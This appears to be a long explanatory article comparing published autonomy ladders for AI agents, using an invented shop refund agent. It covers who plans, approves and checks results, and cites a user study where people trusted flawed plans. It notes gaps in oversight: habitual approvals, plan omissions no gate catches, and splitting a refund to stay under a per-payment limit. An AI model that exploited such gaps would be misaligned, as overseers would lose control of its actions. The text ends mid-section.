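# Autonomy levels for AI agents: who plans, who approves actions and who checks the results

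## What an autonomy ladder is and where the idea came from

An autonomy ladder is an ordered set of levels, each defined by what an AI agent does on its own and what a person still does. At the lowest level, the person does nearly everything and the agent helps on request. At the highest, the agent works alone and the person can at most watch. An AI agent here is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, choosing and using tools over several steps. A tool is any program the agent can use to read or change something outside itself, such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment system.

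Autonomy ladders are much older than AI agents. Two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew up the best-known early one in 1978, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and the car industry later adopted the format for automated driving. Both scales deal mostly with who decides and who acts. They cover little about who makes the plan or who checks the outcome, and both questions matter a good deal for AI agents.

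### The working cycle and the three places to enter it

An invented online shop uses a support agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for 60 euros back. The agent gets its goal from that message and the shop's standing instructions. It then plans, turning the goal into an ordered set of intended steps before anything outside the agent changes: find the order, check the delivery record, compare the case with the refund rules, pay, and write to the customer. It carries out the steps by calling tools and observes the result of each call. If the order record shows that the shop already refunded 30 euros last week, the agent replans, pays the remaining 30 euros, and reports the case as closed.

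Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, use six properties to decide whether a system is an agent. A system with minimal agency has a goal, perceives an environment and can act on it. A full agentic system also repeats its cycle of perceiving and acting, adapts to feedback, and has a defined condition for stopping. Planning is not on the list, and an agent can meet all six criteria while choosing each step only after seeing the result of the previous one. ReAct, a method that Liu and colleagues name as a technical milestone, interleaves written reasoning with actions in roughly this way. Such an agent may never produce a complete plan for anyone to read unless the developer makes it write one first.

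If there is a plan, a person can first intervene in the cycle by reviewing it. An employee of the shop reads the five planned steps and removes or adds some before the agent carries any out.

The next check applies to a single action, such as a payment. Once the agent has prepared the payment, execution stops at a gate until an employee or an automated reviewer allows it to continue. Gates make most sense for steps that change something outside the agent, such as paying out money, rather than steps that change nothing, such as looking up an order.

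The last place is the result. After the money has gone, an employee compares the closed case with what the shop owed the customer.

A person can check something different at each of these places. Suppose the agent had never looked for earlier refunds. A reader of the plan could notice the missing step. Someone asked to approve the payment would see a plausible refund of 60 euros for a broken lamp and might well approve it. A check of the finished case could uncover the double payment, but by then the shop would have to ask for its money back.

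Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described a similar sequence of tasks for the human supervisor of a partly automatic system. The supervisor plans, gives the computer commands, monitors their execution, notices when the computer fails or finishes, intervenes in emergencies, and learns from experience. Planning comes first, and the human does it with a computer's help. An AI agent that drafts its own plan takes over this first task but leaves most of the others to the supervisor.

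### Autonomy, capability, permission and agency

People use the word autonomy for several different things, and a ladder that mixes them is hard to apply. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums with nobody supervising. They compare it with an agent that has many tools and can do far more, but has less autonomy because it keeps asking its user for feedback before going on.

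The calculator agent lacks agency, which Feng and colleagues define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, and leave aside whether software can truly intend anything. Operators control agency through permissions, which determine the tools, data and effects an agent may reach. Withdrawing a tool therefore reduces the agent's agency, while adding an approval step reduces its autonomy. Capability is what the agent is able to do, whether or not it may do it alone.

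The shop's agent can also delete customer accounts, which shows how capability, permission, agency and autonomy can differ. The agent might judge deletion requests very well, which is capability. It might hold the credentials to carry them out, which is permission, and those credentials widen its agency. If it still has to ask an employee every time, its autonomy is low. After a bad deletion, the shop could look for a better model, revoke the credentials or add an approval step, depending on what went wrong.

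Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a deliberate design decision and need not rise with capability. As an example, they describe how one agent would behave at each of five levels, given the same model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). These hypothetical descriptions support the conceptual point that one agent can be designed in five ways, but they don't show that all five would work equally well. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that capability may influence autonomy, and that a not very capable agent can run alone on simple, well-scoped tasks. Capability and the task together probably limit which levels are reasonable, and the developer chooses among those.

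*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) draws a similar, older distinction between two senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine manages without outside help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A Roomba is self-sufficient because it vacuums a room without assistance. The paper's example for self-directedness is the Mars rover, which NASA's engineers kept under tight control. A machine that can do all the work of a task, but only when a human tells it to, is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed. An autonomy ladder for agents grades something close to self-directedness. Showing that an agent can finish a task unaided is evidence of self-sufficiency, but it does not settle which level the agent should have.

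### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The 1978 ladder comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report on steering underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. At the time, robots could not do this work fully autonomously, and purely manual control was tedious and error-prone. One experimental system of the period divided the work between the operator and the computer. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator put together a sequence of commands (grasp, turn, pull, and turn again if the nut still resisted), which the computer then carried out. The human did all the planning, including what to do if the nut stuck.

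The ladder named the levels between manual and automatic operation. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, it was meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Later papers usually print a condensed version, paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | All decisions and actions |
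| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a veto comes within a limited time | Vetoing in time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person | Reading the report |
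| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person on request | Asking |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person if it so decides | Nothing, unless informed |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

For the broken lamp, at level 5 the agent proposes the refund and an employee approves it. At level 6, the refund goes out after, say, ten minutes unless somebody objects. At level 7, the agent pays the refund and then sends a note.

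Levels 2 to 4 of the scale concern who finds and narrows down the options, levels 5 and 6 who permits the action, and levels 7 to 9 who hears about it afterwards. Johnson and colleagues object that this mixes the work of the task with the communication around it, and they doubt that the levels form a true order. If a computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn about them, it may have more power than its low level implies. In the shop, likewise, an agent that only prepares cases for a human decision can settle most of them by what it leaves out of its summaries.

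The original table was more detailed than later versions. It filled three pages, with the human's functions in one column, the computer's in another, and arrows showing which depended on which. Its title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", but later authors applied them to whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published descriptions more seriously than anyone expected, and he added in the later book that the original paper was never meant to guide design.

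This narrow scope is worth keeping because a refund case contains several decisive steps, and each could have its own level. Johnson and colleagues also note that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. "Our agent is at level 7" therefore means little unless one knows which task it refers to. A shop does better to assign levels to action classes, which are groups of similar actions with similar consequences, such as refunds under 100 euros.

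### Four stages, and six levels for cars

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) kept the levels but applied them separately to four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The shop might let its agent collect and analyse order data with no human involvement, require human approval for refunds, and let the software make the payment once a refund is approved. A single scale could only represent this arrangement as some sort of average.

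Planning falls mainly in the third stage, since a plan is a selection of actions. But a plan also determines which information the agent will collect, which belongs to the first stage. No stage covers checking the result. The sequence ends when the action is complete, so checking later whether the right customer received the right amount would have to count as a new round of acquiring and analysing information. Someone who designs an agent by working through the four stages can easily fail to assign that check to anybody.

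Ben Shneiderman goes further in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), arguing that the four stages refine the ladder but still imply that full automation is the goal. He proposes separate axes for the degree of automation and the degree of human control, and argues that designers should aim high on both. A shop could let its agent pay every refund on its own and still keep strong control if employees can set a daily limit, stop all payments at once and reverse any of them. A ladder that runs from human control to automation cannot represent this design. It is still useful for recording who must act before a given step goes ahead, though many readers have used it more broadly.

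The autonomy ladder most people know is the car industry's. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* in 2014. The 2021 version has six levels, from 0 for no driving automation to 5 for full automation. The levels grade the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic, and from level 3 upwards the system performs all of it while engaged. Features that only warn the driver fall outside the scale, because they neither do any of the driving nor change the driver's role. This is a good test for agents too, since a dashboard that displays what an agent is doing does not by itself change the agent's level.

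The driving task also excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints. This omission matters little for cars, since passengers generally know where they want to go. But users often give an AI agent only a goal, and a large part of what they want from it is to work out how to reach that goal. Recent ladders for agents, including the five levels of Feng and colleagues, therefore have to cover planning, which the SAE scale could leave out.

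### The shop in figures

The shop's numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Its agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and can also delete accounts. One human review takes 4 minutes and costs 2 euros. A wrong refund costs the shop 80 euros, and a wrongful deletion costs 5,000 euros. The reviewer catches 60% of the agent's errors.

Reviewing every refund request would take nearly 67 hours a day, the full working day of more than eight employees, and would cost 2,000 euros a day. Of every ten wrong refunds the agent proposed, reviewers would still miss four on average, at a cost of 320 euros. They would also miss four in ten wrongful deletions, so each wrongful deletion the agent proposed would still cost an average of 2,000 euros after review.

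One wrongful deletion does as much damage as 62.5 wrong refunds, but a review costs 2 euros in either case. Whether the review is worth the money depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong in that case. With a confidence threshold, the agent must ask a person whenever the estimated probability that it is right falls below a set level.

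## Choosing a scale: how published ladders define their levels

A confidence threshold is only useful once the shop has decided what its agent may do above the threshold and who takes over below it. An autonomy scale is the usual way to write that down. Researchers, companies and industry bodies have published more than a dozen for AI agents since 2023. Most run from 0 or 1 to 4 or 5, like the SAE levels for cars, but they often measure different things.

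### Five roles for the user

An early scale appeared in *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Morris and colleagues, a paper mainly about measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence. Morris and colleagues name each level after the AI's role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists these roles as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent, with "agent" reserved for fully autonomous AI. Nearly everything now sold as an agent would fall below that top level. Morris and colleagues also expected autonomy to rise as AI became more capable.

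Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. Their five levels differ in what the user can still do, and each is named after the user's role. The older scale names its levels after the AI's role, so the two are easy to confuse. For example, "consultant" refers to the AI at the second level of the older scale but to the user at the third level of the newer one.

- L1, user as operator. The user does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for single pieces of work. The agent may suggest an action, but it does nothing until the user invokes it or approves the suggestion.
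- L2, user as collaborator. Both of them plan, divide up the tasks and work in parallel. The user can edit anything the agent has produced and take over its work at any moment.
- L3, user as consultant. The agent leads the planning and does most of the work. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to edit the output directly or take over.
- L4, user as approver. The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user may specify in advance which actions need approval.
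- L5, user as observer. The user can read the activity logs and switch the agent off, but can't give it any input.

The levels differ in who plans, whether the user can take over, and how often the agent consults the user. Users give approval at both L1 and L4, but an L1 user runs the whole workflow, while an L4 user sees only a few decisions from it. The definitions cover planning at every level but include little about checking a finished result, apart from the logs that an L5 user can audit.

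Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In the shop, that is the customer with the broken lamp, who approves nothing and has no off-switch. The employee's role is the one that matters for oversight, and it is the one graded here. A company with a customer-facing agent therefore has to state whose role it is grading.

### Four scales built around permission

Several scales from 2026 start from what an organisation allows. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the oil company ExxonMobil developed for its own reviews. Reviewers rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy, and then choose an Allowed Autonomy Level from A1 to A5. An A1 agent carries out bounded tasks only when a person invokes it. An A2 agent gives advice, and people carry out all the actions. An A3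 agent performs multi-step tasks under supervision, and each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage. At A4, people set goals and limits beforehand and do not approve individual actions. An A5 agent makes and executes decisions within policies that people authorised before it started.

Two of the company's deployed agents run one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 work, but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data downstream. The other advises engineers on oil and gas wells and stays at A2 because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. A company can therefore separate capability from permission in practice. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for either agent, so we can't tell whether the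 chosen levels were right.

The levels in Shajari (2026), *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, come from a prototype for securities trading, and Shajari does not offer them as universal. An A0 agent only observes. At A1 it can analyse, recommend and draft proposals, but cannot itself cause consequential effects. At A2 it acts after a human approves, and at A3 it acts alone within set limits. A4 adds the right to delegate to other agents. Shajari treats the level as a maximum and sets approval rules separately. In the example profile, an agent with a maximum of A3 may place orders of up to $30,000, but any order above $20,000 needs a person's approval.

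*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) grades actions in software security. At L0 a person performs the action. At L1 the machine proposes it, and a person decides and acts. At L2 the machine acts after a person explicitly approves. At L3 the machine acts alone within limits that a person has authorised in advance, and people can veto or halt it and later audit a sample of its actions. At L4 the machine acts, and people hear about it afterwards or not at all. At the higher levels, people decide on whole classes of actions rather than on each action. The scale uses only the decision and implementation stages of the scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, so it does not grade planning separately.

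The last of the four comes from Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, offers it for discussion, not as a finished standard. At Level 0 the AI only informs. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a person approves a plan or a batch of actions, which the agent then carries out. At Level 3 the agent decides alone within boundaries and escalates anything outside them. At Level 4 people watch for anomalies. At Level 5 the system can set its own goals, and Reavis considers this level unsuitable for companies today.

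### The support agent on each scale

Suppose that, for now, the shop lets its agent plan each case itself, and nobody reads the plan. The agent pays refunds under 100 euros without asking. Larger refunds and all account deletions need an employee's approval. Employees can read the logs and stop the agent at any time.

| | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Shajari | Ghanem | Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
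| Range | L1–L5 | A1–A5 | A0–A4 | L0–L4 | 0–5 |
| What changes between levels | The user's role | Directness of human control, and scope | Permission to cause effects, then to delegate | When a person decides | What a person approves |
| Only advises | L1 | A2 | A1 | L1 | 0 |
| Acts on a person's command | L1 | A1 | No separate level | No separate level | No separate level |
| Acts after approval of each action | L1 | A3 | A2 | L2 | 1 |
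| Carries out a plan that a person has reviewed | L2 or L3 | No separate level | No separate level | No separate level | 2 |
| Acts alone within limits | L4 | A3 or A4 | A3 | L3 | 3 |
| Acts alone while people at most watch | L5 | A5 | No separate level | L4 | 4 |
| Planning named separately | Yes | Only in the capability levels | No | No | At Level 2 |
| Checking named separately | Logs at L5 | Supervision at A3 | No | Sample audit at L3 | Monitoring at Level 4 |
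| Shop: refunds under 100 euros | L4 | A3 or A4 | A3 | L3 | 3 |
| Shop: account deletions | L4 | A3 | A2 | L2 | 1 |

The table simplifies some definitions, but the disagreement in its last row is real. Reavis places a deletion that an employee approves each time at Level 1, while Feng and colleagues place it at L4. They differ because Reavis grades the single action, whereas Feng and colleagues grade the employee's part in the whole case, which is small if the employee sees only occasional deletion requests.

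The level assigned to an agent that issues refunds can depend on what counts as reversible. Under the Allowed Autonomy Levels, an agent that pays without asking is at A3 if the shop can reverse the payment or limit the damage, and otherwise at A4. Ghanem's L3 also assumes that actions are reversible. Once a refund has reached the customer's bank account, the shop can only ask for it back, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether that makes the payment reversible.

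The same level label can mean different things in different papers. An A2 system only gives advice on Zheng and colleagues' scale, but acts after approval on Shajari's. In *GATE-DT* (2026), which proposes controls for online retail systems, an A2 system may carry out certain pre-approved, low-risk actions by itself. Ghanem's L2 requires approval of each action, whereas an L2 coding agent in *Soei* (2026) edits files without step-by-step approval. If a supplier calls its product "a level 2 agent" without naming the scale, the shop can't tell what the product may do without approval.

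### Some odd rankings explained

In the Allowed Autonomy Levels, Zheng and colleagues rank an agent that executes tasks (A1) below one that only gives advice (A2), because they order the levels by scope and by who answers for a mistake. An A1 agent's mistake affects only a single call, and the person who made the call can correct it. Bad advice from an A2 agent may spread, because it can degrade a human decision without anyone noticing. The order also matches their capability scale, where a simple model or tool belongs at C1 and an adviser, which has to reason, belongs at C2.

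A second scale, in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), has the same order. Its Level 1 consists of scripts that a human triggers, and "the system decides nothing". At Level 2 the system detects problems and recommends what to do. Both scales rank software by how much judgement it contributes, which is a reasonable way to show who did the thinking but a poor guide to what the software can change. Suppose the shop's security officer doesn't trust a new agent and caps it at A1, the lowest level. The agent may then pay out money whenever an employee clicks a button, but it may not recommend a refund.

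*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running computer services, avoids the problem by defining levels according to the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. By that rule, advising and executing on command would both rank near the bottom, since nothing changes until a person decides.

The two scales also rank plan approval and action approval in opposite orders. For Reavis, an agent has more freedom when the user approves its plan (Level 2) than when the user approves every action (Level 1). For Feng and colleagues, an agent has less freedom when the user reviews its plan (L2 or L3) than when the user approves its actions (L4). Both orders make sense, because Reavis's Level 1 requires approval for every action, while L4 requires it only for consequential ones.

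A low level can also describe a fairly dangerous agent. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, proposes six levels, L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks, and an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its test agents at L2 on this scale. They sent emails, ran commands on a computer and managed files on their own, but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. They would rank much higher on a scale based on permissions. Their low level reflects a missing ability, which is a reason to supervise them more closely.

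A scale's definitions may change when another paper adopts it. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, apply the five user roles to public administration, but their L5 observer can intervene, whereas the original one can only switch the agent off. Under the original definition, a supervisor who spots one bad case among a thousand good ones can respond only by stopping the whole agent.

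### One number per agent, or one per action class

The disagreements so far concern which number to give an agent. A more basic objection is that no single number will do.

In the simple case of the shop, a wrongful deletion does far more harm than a wrong refund, so there is little reason to handle both in the same way. Ghanem argues that "should the tester be autonomous?" is the wrong question to ask about an agent that looks for security holes. Ghanem allows such an agent to run at L4 when it feeds random inputs to a program in an isolated environment, at L3 when it attacks an isolated copy of a system, and at L2 at most when it attacks live systems, even though all three are the same kind of work and the same agent could well do them all.

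Work in other fields has reached similar conclusions. *Soei* grants levels separately for each class of coding task, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting autonomy for each task class at the point where expected harm balances the cost of review. The idea also applies to software that is not an agent in today's sense. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) gives the example of Dupo, a charting program whose modules have different levels of automation.

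An agent's ability to plan and its permission to act can also vary independently. The survey of computer services notes that a system may produce a sophisticated diagnosis while having permission only to read data. A simple controller may carry out one pre-approved repair without any general ability to diagnose. Under the laboratory levels in *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), generating a plan is not enough for a system to reach the top level. The shop could have an agent that plans every case from start to finish but isn't allowed to make payments, or one that makes whatever payments an employee has planned. A single autonomy number in the middle of the scale could describe either agent.

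Figures from real use are consistent with this. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude did roughly 80% of the execution. These figures are second-hand and average over very different users, but they suggest that an average session is fairly autonomous in execution and not very autonomous in planning.

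Osmani's own objection to single-axis ladders concerns a different pair of axes. The target is a popular ladder by the programmer Steve Yegge, which runs from using no AI to building one's own system for coordinating agents. Osmani argues that it merges agency, meaning how far one agent may go alone, with orchestration, meaning how many agents run and who coordinates them. A company could run fifty timid agents or a single bold one. Having made this point, Osmani nevertheless stacks both axes into one climb of six levels:

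- 0, the agent suggests changes.
- 1, it acts but asks before anything consequential.
- 2, it takes on a bounded task.
- 3, it works towards a measurable goal until it meets a stopping condition.
- 4, several agents work in parallel on separate parts.
- 5, a manager agent hands out the work and calls a person only for exceptions.

The shop's refunds would be at level 2 and its deletions at level 1. If the shop ran ten copies of the agent side by side, it would move towards level 4 even though no copy had gained a new permission. This seems to support Osmani's objection, which also applies to Osmani's own ladder.

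Johnson and colleagues' complaint that the classic ten levels mix different things also applies to the new scales. Each step up the Allowed Autonomy Levels both widens the agent's scope and loosens human control, so an agent with a very broad scope and very tight control has no obvious place. Safin and Balta address this kind of problem by grading agency separately from autonomy. Their agency scale runs from reasoning over supplied text (L1) through read-only access (L3) to changes that are hard to undo, such as payments (L5). The shop's agent is then at autonomy L4 and agency L5. Separate grades also resolve the puzzle about advice and execution on command, because both have low autonomy but only advice has low agency.

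### Why a single scale keeps its defenders

Reavis argues that rating autonomy with a single number is useful in practice. The SAE levels gave regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers a shared vocabulary, which helped them set expectations and define liability. Companies that use AI agents have nothing comparable, and Reavis estimates from conversations and industry surveys that most have no formal classification of autonomy. Liu and colleagues also cite the SAE levels as evidence that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation, and they adopt the five user roles for their own risk framework. Feng and colleagues themselves propose certificates that state an agent's maximum level.

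A shared scale is already useful for comparing products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and required each to reach at least L2 on the scale of user roles. A list of permissions for every action of every product could not have served as an entry rule. But the shared vocabulary is fragile. The index calls its minimum "intermediate autonomy", a term from a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), where it is the third of five levels, so level 3 on one scale became L2 on another. Readers can follow the conversion only because the index quotes both definitions.

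The comparison with cars is also weaker than it looks, because SAE levels grade one task, driving, which is much the same for every car. Agents issue refunds, repair databases and write software, and a buyer can't predict much about any of these jobs from a single level number. Reavis seems to see the difficulty and leaves open whether a system might warrant Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others.

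Safety is a better reason than communication to look at the whole agent, because a sequence of actions can cause harm even if each is acceptable alone. In the drilling-data system, every component was at capability C3, but together they could find a gap, diagnose its cause and start the repair, which made the system C4. Zheng and colleagues therefore insist on assessing the composed system. The shop has a similar problem on a smaller scale. An agent that may pay up to 99 euros without asking could settle a claim for 180 euros in two payments of 90. Neither payment would break the rule, so the limit has to apply to the total per order.

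The two sides mostly want the number for different purposes. Inside the company, a separate level for each class of action works better, because it defines exactly when the software must stop. These levels take more work to maintain, since each new tool needs a class and each class needs a rule, and they need overall limits to cover combinations of actions. For buyers and regulators, the shop can still derive a single level, for instance the highest level of any action that changes something outside the agent. On Ghanem's scale that would be L3, because of the small refunds. The shop should give the name of the scale and the list of levels by action class along with that level, or a buyer might assume that the agent also deletes accounts by itself.

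### Criteria for choosing a scale

Zheng and colleagues judge a scale by its rigour, stability and usability. Rigour means that different reviewers assign the same level to similar systems. The shop can test this in an afternoon by having two employees use the definitions to classify the same ten actions, then comparing their answers. Where the answers differ, the shop probably needs its own definition of a word such as "reversible" or "consequential". Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to study how such judgements vary across applications.

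To keep its levels stable, a scale should define them by visible behaviour and decision-making authority rather than by what current models can do. Mirsky's scale may be useful for research, but it works poorly for setting permissions because a new model that is better at recognising its limits could move the shop's agent from L2 to L3 without any change in what the agent is allowed to do.

A scale with few levels is easier to use, which matters because not only engineers but also lawyers and risk managers have to apply it. Reavis wonders whether three levels would be enough. They might be for many small companies, which could use one level where the agent suggests actions, one where it asks before acting, and one where it acts within limits.

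The comparison also shows that a scale's levels should separate advice from action, so that the lowest level doesn't unexpectedly include payments. If the scale grades only actions, as Ghanem's and Shajari's do, the company has to record separately who reviews the plan and who checks the result.

Ghanem's scale fits the shop best of the five in the table. Order lookups can be at L4, refunds under 100 euros at L3, and larger refunds and deletions at L2. L3 requires the shop to audit a sample of the small refunds and to make them reversible, neither of which it has arranged yet. It could easily make them reversible by holding each payment for an hour before it leaves the shop's account.

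## Deciding who plans: where automated planning sits on the ladder

The levels the shop has just chosen cover lookups, payments and deletions, but not the plans behind them. For now the agent plans every case, and nobody reads the plans. The shop never chose this arrangement, though it may turn out to be sensible.

### Drafting, editing, approving and revising

Planning authority has four parts, which can be split among people and programs: drafting, editing, approving and revising the plan. The drafter proposes the steps and their order. Someone may then edit the draft, directly or by asking for changes, and someone may approve it, which starts execution. During execution, someone has to revise the plan when a step fails or produces an unexpected result. Approval means little if the agent can revise the plan freely afterwards.

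In the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, these parts pass to the agent more or less one at a time.

| Level and user's role | Drafts | Edits | Approves | Revises during execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | User | User | User | User |
| L2, collaborator | Agent makes a first draft | User, directly | User | Either; the user can take over |
| L3, consultant | Agent | Agent, on the user's comments | User, by reviewing the plan | Agent, with the user's advice |
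| L4, approver | Agent | Agent | Nobody; the user only sees the plan | Agent, unless it gets stuck |
| L5, observer | Agent | Agent | Nobody | Agent, freely |

The largest change in planning is between L3 and L4. In Feng and colleagues' example, an L3 user tells the agent that they want to read the research questions before it does any quantitative analysis, so the agent removes the analysis step and regenerates the plan. An L4 user sees much the same plan, but the agent shows it only for transparency and does not wait for comments. The user may still get to approve a consequential action later.

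The levels are less clear about how plans get revised. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should handle a requested change that leads to a series of others. They also don't say whether an L2 or L3 agent that changes its own plan must get approval for the change, so a company adopting these levels has to write that rule itself.

### Three places to put automated planning

Suppose one agent plans for itself and another acts only after approval. Which has more autonomy? There are three reasonable answers.

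The argument for placing automated planning below gated action is that a plan changes nothing by itself. An agent can write "delete the account" into a plan without deleting the account. If every consequential step later needs a person's approval, even a terrible plan wastes only the time spent reading it. The survey of computer-service agents in the previous section ranks systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision, which puts an agent that only plans near the bottom. The weakness of this argument is that a gate can stop only the steps an agent proposes, so it can't restore one the plan leaves out, such as the search for earlier refunds.

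Others would make approving the plan the main checkpoint, since one approval can settle many later actions. Someone who reads a plan for twenty database changes can judge whether they belong together, which is hard to see from twenty separate requests. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magentic-UI* that an agent may work for minutes or hours, so it is much less wasteful to clear up a misunderstanding before the agent starts. In software development, *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) treats an agreed specification as a contract between people and agents. Reviewers can then compare the finished work with the specification instead of reconstructing what someone asked for in a chat. The paper is conceptual and relies mostly on practitioners' reports, so it explains why this might work but doesn't measure whether it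 does.

The remaining option is to give planning its own axis. Reviewing a plan and requiring approval for an action protect against different mistakes, and a single scale makes it easy to substitute one for the other. As noted in the previous section, a single scale can also give the same level to an agent that plans refunds but can't pay them and to one that only pays refunds an employee has planned. The drawback of the extra axis is a second entry to maintain for every action class.

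These answers depend partly on facts. Approving the plan works as the main check only if reviewers notice bad plans and agents stick to good ones. Automated planning belongs near the bottom of the ladder only if handing planning to the agent has little effect on what happens later.

### What a 39% rejection rate means

People treat plans differently from single requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic thinks the low figure suggests that many people approve these requests out of habit. The August announcement says most users will no longer see them by default.

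The figures measure how often people rejected plans and single actions, but not whether those decisions were right, so they can't show that people catch mistakes in plans and miss them in single actions. A developer may reject a workable plan because it uses an unfamiliar library, covers more than the developer had in mind, or prompted a better idea. An employee who rejected 39% of plans at random would stop about 39% of the flawed ones and 39% of the sound ones. If people were detecting errors, they would reject flawed plans at a higher rate than sound ones, but Anthropic doesn't report either rate.

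Some of the gap may also come from the size of plans. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual decisions and a plan contains 16 of them. If the objections are independent, the chance that the user objects to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. So a user who was no more attentive to plans than to single requests could produce both of Anthropic's figures. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published how many decisions a typical plan contains. Most permission requests are also probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a low rejection rate is partly what one would hope for.

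The comparison does show engagement. People respond to plans often enough that a plan is a good place to ask them what they want. To learn whether they also find errors there, one needs plans with known flaws. (Anthropic did plant dangerous commands among single requests, but not in plans.)

### A test with flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. The analysis covers 248 people recruited online, who each worked on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a TV repair and setting an alarm. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, had a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the initial plans were sound and three flawed. About a quarter of the participants could only edit the plans, a quarter could only correct the agent during execution, a quarter could do both, and the rest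 could do neither.

Participants had to say whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. Between 75% and 97% of each group judged the plan correctly in tasks where the initial plan was sound, compared with 3% to 27% in tasks where it was flawed. Letting participants edit the plan did not reliably improve their judgements, and in the alarm task it made them worse.

The currency task is the clearest case. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it missed a transaction every time. Of the participants who could not edit this plan, 80% to 89% said they trusted it.

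For the other flawed plans, the trust figures make the participants' judgment look slightly worse than it was. The credit-card plan fell short of the researchers' standard, but it still led to the right result 78% of the time with no human involvement, so trusting it was not foolish.

Editing raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But the three sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 because some people's edits made them worse. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% among those who couldn't intervene later. Involvement in planning also increased mental effort and lowered people's confidence in the plans. Across all six tasks, the four groups succeeded between 47% and 56% of the time, and involvement in planning made no significant difference.

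In the same experiment, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where it worked from a top-rated plan, or about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right action but gave it a wrong value, and in nearly all the others it failed to produce a valid action. In the travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases when nobody could intervene during execution and in 22% to 23% when somebody could.

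Current models would surely make far fewer of these execution errors. The finding about people is probably less dated, since participants accepted the flawed plans because the plans looked orderly and complete, and newer models write plans that look at least as good. However, the participants were paid online workers with no money of their own at stake. An employee who knows the refund rules by heart might notice more flaws.

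### Plans that change along the way

He et al. did not let participants change a plan once execution had begun. This simplified the experiment but excluded revision, the fourth part of planning authority. Two research systems handle revision in different ways.

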